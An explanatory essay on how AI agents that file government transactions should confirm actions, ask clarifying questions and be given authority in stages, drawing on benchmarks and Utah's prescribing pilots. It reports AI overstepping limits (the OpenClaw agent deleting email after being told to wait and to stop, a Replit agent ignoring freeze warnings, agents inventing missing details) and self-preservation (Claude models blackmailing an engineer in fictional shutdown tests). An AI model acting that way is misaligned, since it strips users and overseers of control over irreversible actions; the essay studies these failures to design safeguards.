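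The revision made it easier for users to give up that control. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the Spec's root level, where nobody can override it, to user level, where users can explicitly do so. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but also reports the view of Claude Opus, an AI model, that it changes little in practice because of what users could already do.

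Confirmation could matter more in a government service, where a citizen in a hurry might type "stop asking and just do it". That is a reasonable request for routine certificates, but it shouldn't remove the warning that paying a fine ends the right to contest it. Under the Spec, users direct the model within limits set by the application's builder, in this case the department. The department should therefore state in its instructions to the model which confirmations a citizen cannot switch off, and have the software that submits transactions enforce them.

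Three other provisions are useful for binding transactions. The model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. Without this rule, an assistant that mistook a live register for a training copy could make a real filing, thinking it was an exercise. The model also should not get round a prohibition by delegating the act to another agent. Finally, if users might regret a request, such as sending an angry email (OpenAI's example), the model can raise what they may have overlooked, but must not treat its prediction of what they will choose as their actual choice. If Megan asks the assistant to pay a parking penalty, it may mention that she has grounds for a challenge, and should then pay if she still wants to.

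These are aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models in public use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the attention to character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The difference matters in Britain, where Anthropic's model runs the employment assistant for GOV.UK. A model with sound character may do better in a situation nobody foresaw, such as when a user seems to be typing under someone else's orders. But prudence is hard to audit, whereas an auditor can check from a log whether the assistant showed the amount before every payment. A department therefore needs specific rules for binding transactions, whichever company supplies the model.

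### The agent that was told to wait

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her email account to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting messages anyway and continued after she told it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote afterwards, and she had to run to the computer where it was working.

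The same arrangement had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). It probably failed on Yue's real inbox because that inbox was much larger. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job exceeds that limit, the agent's software may compress the earlier text into a summary. In this case the summary appears to have left out Yue's rule, which left the agent working without it and still able to delete emails.

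When she asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". Her question contained the rule, so the reply is poor evidence that the agent had the rule in its context when it started deleting, or that it knowingly disobeyed.

Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, says the underlying mistake was putting the control in the same place as the thing it controls. The instruction to wait was just part of the text the model was processing, and later text could displace it or seem to contradict it. Repeating the instruction more forcefully may not help. *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (Digital Applied, 2026) lists a July 2025 incident at the software company Replit in which an agent ignored 11 freeze warnings written in capital letters.

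Yue's request required only permission to read her email. If OpenClaw had had no command for deleting email, or if the command had required her to press a button, losing the instruction would have done no damage. A government assistant should likewise have no access to the command that submits an application while a citizen is asking what her options are. Once she approves a transaction, the software should make the command available for that transaction only.

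An agent can behave well for weeks and then fail, so a successful pilot may not show that an assistant is safe. Testers tend to use short conversations and tidy records, while a real citizen may upload six years of letters about a disputed benefit. A department should include some very long cases in its tests and check whether the assistant still asks for confirmation at the end. It also needs a stop button that directly blocks the assistant's access to the register, because a typed "stop" is only another message for the model to interpret.

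SmarterArticles reports that in an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of cases, across thousands of test runs. Astra's rates are much lower but come from different tests, so comparing the two is a poor measure of how much agents have improved.

### Approving without reading

Even when the agent cannot press the confirmation button itself, the safeguard depends on the attention of the person who can. Some of the best evidence on this comes from web browsers, which have shown people security warnings for many years. Digital Applied cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt, based on 25.4 million warnings, in which people clicked through 70.2% of the warnings that Chrome displayed when it could not confirm that a site's connection was secure. It also cites a 2020 review in *Frontiers in Psychology*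 that found that attention fades after two or three exposures to the same message.

Clicking through is not always careless, since some of those people probably knew the site and had good reason to trust it. The study was also about warnings of possible danger, whereas a confirmation describes something the user has just asked for. People might read a confirmation more carefully because they want the right result, or less carefully because they already expect to agree. For a government assistant, the more worrying finding is that attention fades. A citizen moving house could see five confirmations in ten minutes and miss a wrong address in the fifth.

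More accurate agents could make users more likely to approve transactions without checking them. A user soon learns to check an agent that gets one transaction in eight wrong. If the agent gets only one in a thousand wrong, the user may approve correct drafts for years before seeing a mistake, and by then will probably have stopped checking.

### Ten thousand mistakes

The number of mistakes that get through depends on how reliably the agent asks for confirmation and how carefully the user checks. Suppose assistants prepare 10,000 mistaken transactions and ask for confirmation in 95% of these cases, and users catch 80% of the mistakes they are shown. The assistants submit 500 without asking. Users see the other 9,500, stop 7,600 and approve 1,900, so 2,400 mistakes get through in total. Both percentages are invented, though 95% is in a plausible range for how often an agent asks when it should.

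If *a* is the share of mistakes the agent asks about and *c* is the share of those that users catch, the share of all mistakes that users don't catch is 1 − *ac*. The table changes one number at a time.

| Agent asks | Users catch | Submitted without asking | Approved by mistake | Total that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 500 | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
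| 95% | 90% | 500 | 950 | 1,450 |
| 95% | 30% | 500 | 6,650 | 7,150 |

Making the agent ask every time prevents 400 of the 2,400 mistakes, while raising the users' catch rate by ten percentage points prevents 950. Developers have concentrated on how often the agent asks, perhaps because they can test it without recruiting participants. The last row shows what would happen if people caught only 30% of mistakes, roughly the share of browser warnings that users heeded. This is not a forecast, but it shows that a 95% asking rate does little to prevent mistakes when people approve by habit.

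The formula is probably too optimistic in assuming that the mistakes an agent doesn't ask about are as easy to catch as the rest. An agent that fails to recognise a step as consequential is likely to describe it badly too, so even if software forced the agent to ask, the user might not notice the problem.

Departments can measure *c* directly by inviting volunteers to use a copy of the service with made-up records, planting a wrong name or penalty number in a few drafts, and counting how many people approve those drafts. The test should run for several weeks, because volunteers will pay far more attention to their first confirmation than to their fortieth.

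### What the citizen should see

An example in OpenAI's account of Operator shows how a confirmation can fall short. The user asks Operator to delete all emails with a certain label. Operator replies that it has selected them and is about to delete them, and asks whether to proceed. The user can still stop the deletion, but Operator doesn't mention how many emails there are or whether the user can recover them, so a user who has just asked for the deletion will presumably say yes.

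A useful confirmation includes information that could change the citizen's mind. The mistakes in the earlier cases suggest six things to include. The table applies them to Megan's TfL penalty, with some invented details.

| What to show | What it helps to catch | Megan's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The wrong record | Megan Price, keeper of AB12 CDE |
| Act | A misread request | Pay penalty TL-4471 |
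| Amount | A wrong or changed price | £80, from the card ending 1234 |
| Legal effect | A right given up unknowingly | Closes the case, so you can no longer challenge it |
| Deadline | Needless haste, or a missed discount | Pay £80 or challenge by 14 June |
| Way to undo | A false belief that it can easily be reversed | Only TfL can refund this payment |

Ordinary software, not the model, should fill in these details from the transaction it is about to submit. For a few very serious acts, the confirmation should also go to a separate device.

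The confirmation screen should quote the request that started the transaction. If Megan sees "You wrote: sort out my TfL fine" directly above "Pay penalty TL-4471", she has a chance to notice that she didn't mean to pay it. Nothing on the screens in *Williams* reminded the employee which client had asked for the divorce.

A button's label should also describe what pressing it does, because even someone who reads nothing else will probably read the button. The divorce portal's "Save and continue" could appear on any page of any form. "Pay £80 and close the case" is better, and "Challenge it instead" should be just as prominent.

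Six items are a lot for a phone screen, so the assistant should leave out any that don't apply, such as the amount for a free change of address. If a citizen has approved a similar transaction before, the assistant should put any changes at the top, such as a higher fee or a new payee. Acts that are hard to reverse should look different from routine ones, or people will approve both in the same way.

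### When the assistant should not ask

Digital Applied argues that whether an agent should ask depends on whether its action can be undone. Reversibility is a good starting point, but the likelihood and severity of a mistake matter as well. Suppose the assistant gets 1% of one type of transaction wrong, and citizens catch 80% of those mistakes when asked to confirm. They will read 125 confirmations for every mistake they catch, which takes about ten minutes at five seconds each. Asking is therefore worthwhile if a mistake would usually cause them more than ten minutes of trouble.

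An income certificate for the wrong year falls below the ten-minute threshold if the citizen notices at once and can get another in a minute. It is well above the threshold if the assistant sends the certificate straight to a bank, which may refuse a loan because of it. Losing the right to challenge a penalty is far worse than losing ten minutes. If the error rate dropped to 0.1%, people would spend about 100 minutes reading for each mistake they caught, and a department could reasonably drop the prompt for more of its minor transactions. The department should set the threshold somewhat higher than this calculation suggests, because every needless prompt also makes people less attentive to the next one.

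The assistant doesn't need confirmation to look up a record the citizen has asked about, check whether she is eligible or fill in a draft, provided that it doesn't pass her information to anyone new. It also doesn't need confirmation for a renewal that falls within a standing consent, such as Huda's limit of 400 dirhams, if the citizen has had notice and nothing has changed.

The assistant should stop an action as soon as a citizen tells it to. If she asks it to cancel a payment that it hasn't sent yet, a confirmation screen only gives the payment more time to go through, and she can always request the payment again. Withdrawing an application that has already gone to a registry is different, because she may lose her place in a queue or miss a deadline. The assistant should tell her this before it withdraws the application.

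On-screen approval is too weak a safeguard for a few acts. OpenAI had Operator refuse bank transactions, but such refusals are unreliable. In later tests, ChatGPT agent refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. A department that doesn't want its assistant to apply for final divorce orders should not give it a tool that can do so. The assistant could still explain the procedure, gather the documents and book an appointment with staff who can check that the applicant understands what the order will do.

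## Unclear instructions: experiments on when agents ask, and how they are trained to

A confirmation screen appears after the assistant has chosen one interpretation of an instruction, and a citizen who doesn't know the official terms may approve the wrong transaction. One person who types "close my business" may want to stop trading for a year but keep the company, while another may want it removed from the register permanently. Either could think "Apply to strike off Northside Catering Ltd" was correct. A clarifying question lets the citizen compare the possible meanings before the assistant drafts anything for approval.

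### What the citizen can settle

An assistant can be unsure what the citizen wants, what the facts are or what the law requires. Asking her helps mostly with what she wants, since only a company's owner knows whether she means to trade again. The question should describe results instead of using the official names of procedures: "Do you want to keep the company but stop trading, or remove it from the register permanently?" It should also include an "I'm not sure" option, because an owner who has to choose between two unfamiliar procedures may guess.

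The assistant should often look facts up rather than ask for them. The register lists the company's directors, so asking the owner how many there are wastes her time and may produce a worse answer. But the assistant should ask her whether the company still has money in an account, because she may be the only person who can tell it, and the money would go to the Crown when the company is dissolved.

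She can't decide what the law requires. If a majority of three directors must sign, her "yes" to "Are you allowed to do this alone?" doesn't change that requirement, and the department might later hold the answer against her. The assistant should find the rule itself or pass the case to an official.

The law may also rule out what the citizen asked for. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank customer who has lost a wallet and wants to freeze a card. Given the card's transaction history, the bank's policies require the agent to cancel the card instead. An agent that asked "Freeze or cancel?" before checking would offer a choice the customer doesn't have. The agent should first check the rule, then explain why freezing isn't possible and ask whether to cancel.

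### When a question is worth asking

The assistant should ask when the chance of misreading the instruction, multiplied by the harm a misreading would do, is greater than the burden of asking.

Suppose the assistant has a 3% chance of misreading an instruction, and a clarifying question would take the citizen one minute to answer. If the transaction is a certificate that takes 10 minutes to replace, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.03 × 10, or 0.3 minutes. That is less than the minute needed to answer, so the assistant should issue the certificate. If the transaction is a dissolution that takes 3,000 minutes to repair, the expected loss is 90 minutes, so it should ask. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of misreading is above 10% for the certificate, or above one in 3,000 for the dissolution.

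The assistant should also ask only when the answer could change what it does. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the answer both to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and to improve its next actions. If the assistant asked a driver why she moved, it might learn a lot about her, but it would update her licence the same way whatever she said.

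Answers can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that adapt to their users, includes a formal version of the rule in which a question carries a fixed penalty and its answer has a known chance of being wrong. If the assistant simply follows the answer, asking replaces the original risk of misreading with the risk of a mistaken answer, *q*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *C* > *k*. The question about dissolution then saves 30 minutes on average instead of 90 if 2% of owners would choose the wrong option, which is still well worth a minute, but it saves nothing if 3% would.

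An assistant can do better by combining the answer with what it already knows. For example, if the owner chooses permanent removal but renewed the company's food licence for another year that morning, the assistant should mention the licence and check again. *CAPTURE* also assumes that answers are equally likely to be wrong in either direction. That seems doubtful for a question such as "Shall I dissolve it?", since people in a hurry tend to agree. Its calculation shows when a question could help, but *CAPTURE* offers it "not as evidence about how accurate real clarification is".

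A later confirmation screen lowers the expected loss, but the assistant may still need to ask a question. If citizens catch 80% of misreadings there, the expected loss from the dissolution falls from 90 minutes to 18. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because an owner who doesn't know what "strike off" means can read the screen carefully and still approve it.

### Where the rule fails

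The calculation depends on the assistant's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. If it puts the chance of misreading "close my business" at one in 10,000, it calculates an expected loss of 0.3 minutes and files the application. If the real chance is 3%, the expected loss is actually 90 minutes, and the calculation would not reveal the error. The estimates are worst when the assistant never considers the other meaning, for example that an ice-cream seller who writes "close my business" in October may mean for the winter.

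A department can instead estimate the chance from its own records by counting how often citizens correct or reverse each type of transaction. It hardly needs an estimate for the most serious acts. A 1 in 3,000 chance of misunderstanding is enough to justify asking before dissolving a company, and almost no everyday wording is clear enough to bring the chance below that. The department can therefore require the assistant to ask unless the citizen has named the company and said she wants it permanently removed. The model's judgement then matters mainly for minor transactions, where a bad estimate does little damage.

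Some harms can't sensibly be measured in minutes. Nobody can say how many minutes it is worth spending to keep a new address from a violent former partner, or to avoid ending a marriage that neither spouse wanted to end. If someone picked a very large number, the result would depend on that choice. The assistant should always have to ask before acts that risk such harms, or a person should handle them.

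The rule can also overlook people other than the owner. She spends a minute answering the question, but her staff and creditors share the loss if the assistant dissolves the wrong company. An assistant that leaves their losses out of its calculation will ask too rarely.

The burden of a question also depends on how many the person has already answered. One question takes a minute, but a seventh may make someone abandon the application. If an extra question led one claimant in 200 to give up a benefit worth £1,000, it would cost claimants an average of £5 each, far more than the value of the time spent answering it. An assistant that helps people claim benefits should therefore look up whatever it can and ask the remaining questions together.

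### τ-bench: simulated customers and written rules

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of agents that talk to customers and change records. It came from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, and it simulates a shop and an airline, each with a database, a set of tools and a written policy. GPT-4 played the customers. Its private instructions described who the customer was and what they wanted, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging a chair, and it revealed these details in conversation. The agent had to work out the request, follow the policy and make the right changes to the database.

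Both policies required the agent to list the details of any change and "obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed" before making it. Software then compared the final database with the one correct result and checked that the agent had told the customer any figures they needed.

Yao and colleagues pointed out a gap in this scoring. An agent that returned the right bottle without asking had broken the policy, but it could still get full marks because the database looked the same as if it had asked. A high score on τ-bench is therefore weak evidence that an agent asks before it acts. A department copying the design should also check that the log contains an approval before every change.

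Yao and colleagues also measured consistency with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all of *k* separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at one task, its score for a single attempt is 75%. The chance that two attempts picked at random from the eight both succeeded is about 54%, and the chance for all eight is zero. This standard suits government because a citizen whose case is handled wrongly isn't helped by the assistant's success on other attempts.

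GPT-4o, the best model tested, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its chance of completing the same shop task eight times in a row was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, a 61% success rate would have produced eight straight successes only 2% of the time. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain tasks, while others succeeded almost every time. An operator that can identify the unreliable requests can send them to staff.

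Three kinds of mistake explained 36 failed shop conversations that Yao and colleagues examined:

- In 55%, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information.
- In 25%, it misapplied the rules. For example, the shop allowed only one exchange per order, but the agent exchanged one item first and then couldn't exchange the second.
- In 19%, it completed only part of the request. One customer wanted to correct the address on all their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

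The customer with two items had approved the first exchange without knowing it would block the second. The confirmation failed because it didn't mention this. Yao and colleagues thought that customers "(rightfully)" don't know such rules and that the agent has to allow for this.

Another experiment removed the written policy. GPT-4o's score for the shop fell only from 61% to 57%, presumably because common sense covers most rules about returning a purchase. Its score for the airline, whose baggage and refund rules are more arbitrary, fell from 33% to 11%. Official rules on who may close a company or contest a fine are probably more like the airline's.

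τ-bench was never a good test of unclear instructions, however. Yao and colleagues needed each task to have one correct result, so they ran it repeatedly and edited the customer's instructions until they were sure no ambiguity remained. The agent had to draw out details from a customer who knew exactly what they wanted. It never met an owner who says "close" and hasn't decided what she means.

### Scores up to late 2026

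Newer models do much better on these tasks, and researchers have built harder ones. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents through conversation, describes τ²-bench, which added 114 tasks in telephone support. In these tasks the customer can also operate equipment, so the agent has to give instructions as well as act. A house move also has steps for the user to carry out, such as the phone call about the Direct Debit.

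τ-Knowledge added a simulated bank called τ-Banking. The agent no longer gets the rules at the start. As *Learning on the Job* (2026) explains, it has to search the bank's documents to find both the rules and the tools. There are 698 documents, and an average task requires about 19 of them and nearly 10 tool calls. This is closer to the position of a government assistant, which would have to work from guidance that officials wrote over many years for different purposes.

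| Test | What makes it harder | Best reported single-attempt score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, 2024 | Following a written policy with a simulated customer | 61% (shop), 35% (airline) |
| τ-bench tasks in text, later models | Same kind of task | About 85% |
| τ-voice | The customer speaks, and either side may interrupt | 30% in August 2025, 67% in April 2026 |
| τ-Banking | The agent must find the rules | 25.5% in March 2026, about 37% by August 2026 |

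The second and third rows come from Sierra, which reached the 85% figure with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Sierra has also corrected faults in older tasks, so part of any change in scores since 2024 may come from those corrections. The most recent banking figure is based on Sierra's estimate that models could still gain about 63 percentage points. Sierra made that estimate before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were released, so the best score may now be higher.

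Agents had difficulty finding the rules, and often misapplied them even when they had the right text. When Shi and colleagues gave them the necessary documents, the best score rose only to about 40%. Agents were also unreliable when they had to search, and no model completed more than 13.4% of the tasks four times in a row.

*τ-Emotion-Bench*, published in October 2026, covers ten subject areas and 173 tools and gives its simulated users emotions. An upset or impatient citizen may well answer a question differently from a calm one. But the paper's comparison of benchmarks classifies τ-bench, τ²-bench and τ-Emotion-Bench as tests with a clear goal, so progress on them mostly shows that agents have become better at carrying out clear requests.

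### Experiments on asking too little and too much

In tests where information is missing or ambiguous, models often ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several of these tests. In ClarifyMT-Bench, ten language models asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem got worse as conversations grew longer. In Noisy-ToolBench, researchers removed or altered details in requests, and agents tended to invent the missing details instead of asking for them.

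An invented detail is especially dangerous in a government transaction because it can look valid. If an owner doesn't give her company number and the assistant makes one up, the registry may reject it, or the number may belong to someone else's company.

The banking test shows that failing to ask can also waste time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 performed about equally well when they could search the documents freely, but GPT-5.2 ran about 2.3 times as many search commands and took about nine times as long. Shi and colleagues say that unclear requests were one common cause of such inefficiency. Some models committed early to one interpretation, or switched between unfocused searches, when they could have asked the customer.

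As with confirmations, a test also has to count needless questions. *AgentAbstain* does this by pairing each case in which the agent should hold back with a similar one in which it should act. For example, "close my business" could be paired with "permanently remove Northside Catering Ltd from the register". An agent that always asks would score 50%, because it gets every unclear request right and every clear one wrong. An agent that never asks would get the same score for the opposite reason. Counting only the pairs in which an agent gets both cases right is a better measure of judgement, because both of these agents would score zero.

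In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver in time, but nobody had told it the deadline. It could ask a person or search six documents, which might contain the deadline among outdated versions and requirements for other purchases. It could also get on with work that didn't depend on the deadline, such as finding each supplier's current quote.

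The experiment compared four policies, including one that always asked and one that searched once before asking. It varied the cost of searching and how available the person was, and ran each policy on ten sets of four tasks in each of four settings. A government assistant faces the same choices. While a citizen is away from her phone, it can check the register, draft the parts of the form that are certain and save its questions for one message. It should do nothing binding in the meantime, because work done without her is harmless only if it can be discarded.

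Results from procurement may not carry over to citizens, though. Unlike a buyer's deadline, which someone has written down, an owner's intention may not exist in any document, and she may form it only when the assistant explains the options.

### How developers train a model to ask

Training usually begins with example dialogues. Developers write or generate conversations in which the assistant responds well, then adjust the model to make those responses more likely. The examples must include both clear requests that the assistant carries out at once and unclear ones that it asks about. If every example contains a question, the model will learn to ask even when a request is clear.

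Next, the assistant practises with simulated citizens. A second language model plays each citizen and is given an intention, such as "You want to stop trading for a year to look after your mother. You will say 'close my business'. You have never heard of striking off a company." The assistant sees only the request. It can ask questions, look at records and submit transactions to a copy of the register. Afterwards, software compares the register with the citizen's intention, much as τ-bench does.

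The developer then scores the conversation. This example uses invented values:

- The right result earns 10 points.
- Each question loses 1 point.
- A wrong certificate loses 5 points, and a wrong dissolution loses 100.

If a model has a 3% chance of misreading the instruction, dissolving the company without asking scores an average of 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100, or 6.7 points. Asking first scores 9, assuming the answer is reliable. For a certificate, acting at once scores 9.55 and asking scores 9. The model therefore scores higher if it asks before dissolving the company but handles the certificate without asking.

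Both penalties matter. If asking carried no penalty, it would earn 10 points every time, and the model would learn to ask about everything. If a wrong dissolution earned zero points instead of a penalty, acting at once would earn 9.7 points on average, more than asking, and the model would learn to risk dissolving companies by mistake.

Over many conversations, reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores. *MUA-RL* trains agents this way, using conversations of several turns. A single score at the end doesn't show which question helped, so an assistant might ask three questions, two of them pointless, and get credit for all three.

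*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) proposes CIGAsk, a method that scores each clarifying question separately. Its example is a request for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. CIGAsk measures the probability that a fixed copy of a model assigns to the correct answer, with and without the user's reply in the conversation. The reward is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. If the reply "2019" raises the probability from 50% to 95%, the reward is about 0.64. If the assistant asked what currency the user prefers and the probability stayed at 50%, the reward would be zero. A separate reward teaches the model when to ask.

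This method needs a known correct answer. Simulated citizens provide one because the developer wrote their intentions, but real citizens seldom do. The simulation can also make questions look more useful than they are. Shi and colleagues note that many simulated users accidentally give away information about what should happen next. For example, a simulated owner who replies "I mean dormant, not struck off" uses a term that a real owner probably wouldn't know. Developers should therefore include simulated citizens who misunderstand the question, answer a different one or change their minds.

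### Does the training carry over?

No developer can write examples for every form and every way of asking for it, so the training has to work in situations it didn't include. The most detailed evidence on this comes from research on more dramatic misconduct. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to prevent this and two similar behaviours, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

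Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced its average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

They then trained the model on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. These conversations were quite different from the test, but they lowered the rate to about 1%. Reaching that rate with material that closely matched the test had taken 28 times as much data. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial, as the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution.

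A department or its supplier could try something similar. Besides practising on the forms themselves, the model could advise a fictional clerk who has received a vague letter about closing a company, and explain why the clerk should write back before doing anything. Listing the real tools in the training conversations may also help. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises, behaviour in the misconduct tests improved faster, even though the exercises never required the tools.

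This is only an analogy, because a model that blackmails an engineer knowingly does wrong, while a model that dissolves a company when the owner wanted a break may have excellent values and a poor sense of what "close" can mean. Good reasons might teach it to care about the difference between a temporary closure and a dissolution without helping it notice that the instruction is ambiguous.

In December, however, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of an Anthropic research team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update came seven months after the same company's *Teaching Claude Why*, so the successes reported in that earlier work should not be taken as typical.

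OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similarly disappointing result. OpenAI trained a model on documents about AI systems behaving well or badly, at a stage between general training and training in specific skills. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests of conversation and action, the kind of document made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the benefits of such documents survived later training. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

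Training seems to work better against a specific fault that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public tests. The same approach could be tried on assistants that act on the wrong reading of a citizen's request once someone builds a good test for that problem.

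That test should stay separate from the training material. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can improve the score without fixing the wider problem, which then becomes harder to detect. A department could give its supplier examples about parking fines and driving licences, and keep requests about companies and benefits for its own checks, because a model that asks sensible questions about a driving licence may not ask them about dissolving a company.

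### What remains untested for government transactions

Most of these experiments used software to play shoppers, passengers or bank customers. Yao and colleagues suggested in 2024 that similar experiments could cover tax and legal work once agents were more capable, but good results there would not show how real citizens respond to an assistant's questions.

Nobody in these studies faced real consequences. A real owner may be tired, frightened of a debt or using her second language, and may answer "yes" just to end the questions. She may also treat the order of the options as advice from the government, so if the assistant always lists permanent removal first, more people might choose it. These effects could be larger than the differences between models, and a simulated citizen would reproduce them only if a developer already knew about them.

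The rule for asking also depends on figures that are mostly unknown: how often requests such as "close my business" have more than one meaning, how often people answer the follow-up question wrongly, and how many give up. A department could measure these before connecting the assistant to any register. Volunteers who have recently closed or paused a business could describe in their own words what they had wanted, then make the request to an assistant working on a copy of the register. Half could use an assistant that asks whenever the rule requires it, and half could use one that goes straight to a confirmation screen.

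The department should then count needless questions, abandoned requests and wrong drafts that people approved. A week later, it should ask each volunteer what they believe the assistant did. If an owner thinks her company is dormant but the copy shows it as dissolved, neither the question nor the confirmation caught the mistake.

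## Utah's prescribing pilot: widening an AI's authority in audited stages

After a good trial on a copy of the register, a department still has to decide how much an assistant may do with real people's records, and how soon. Utah faces the same decision in medicine. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a start-up, began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians oversee the system in three stages.

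Patients answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face. The AI can then choose only from a short list of preapproved creams and other topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot is for adults and excludes severe acne and oral medicines. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For about the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

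Prescribing differs from filing a transaction for a citizen. Someone who moves house tells the assistant what to do, but a patient with acne doesn't ask for a particular cream, so the AI makes a judgement that the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. A pharmacist may question the prescription, and the patient can choose not to use the cream, whereas a register usually acts on whatever it receives. The staging is still instructive, because Utah had to decide how many cases people should check before the software acts alone, and few governments have published such a specific answer.

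### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The office signed its first prescribing agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. The table compares the two pilots as the state first approved them.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
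|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days | Issue new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne |
| Physician approves first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | About the next 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

Nolla's stages are shorter, although starting a treatment usually takes more judgement than continuing one. Nolla's narrow scope partly justifies the shorter stages. Doctronic's list, by contrast, had 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

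Doctronic was still in the first stage about three months after its launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and where the AI and a clinician had disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a determined attacker might exploit. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had planned to measure most of them later.

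In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, complained in a letter that it had learned of the agreement late and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused the request because a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a good reason at the time, but it would not work in the second stage. The exchange shows that one advantage of staging is that people can argue about a system while it still cannot act alone.

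The state later changed the requirement for leaving the first stage. Doctronic had needed 250 prescriptions in total. Spread evenly over 191 drugs, that would have been one or two of each, too few to test any of them properly. Now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, and the state must still approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

### Reporting, stopping and liability

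The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to submit monthly reports. These must include how many renewals the AI approved and refused, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, and a random sample of redacted excerpts. Separating approvals from refusals is useful because a wrongly refused patient may go without medicine, much as a pensioner who gets a wrong "no" may never claim. Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. Before the AI discusses a renewal, it must tell patients how to complain directly to the state.

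The state also receives monthly reports on Nolla. Zach Boyd, director of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that they include the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla share data with outside auditors the state has vetted, if it removes patients' identities from individual records.

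The AI must hand over a case if the patient's records conflict or the patient asks for a person. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company that misses a benchmark can't move to the next stage. The state can also stop a pilot at any time and for any reason. But ending a pilot doesn't recall the prescriptions already issued, so somebody would still have to find the doubtful ones and contact the patients.

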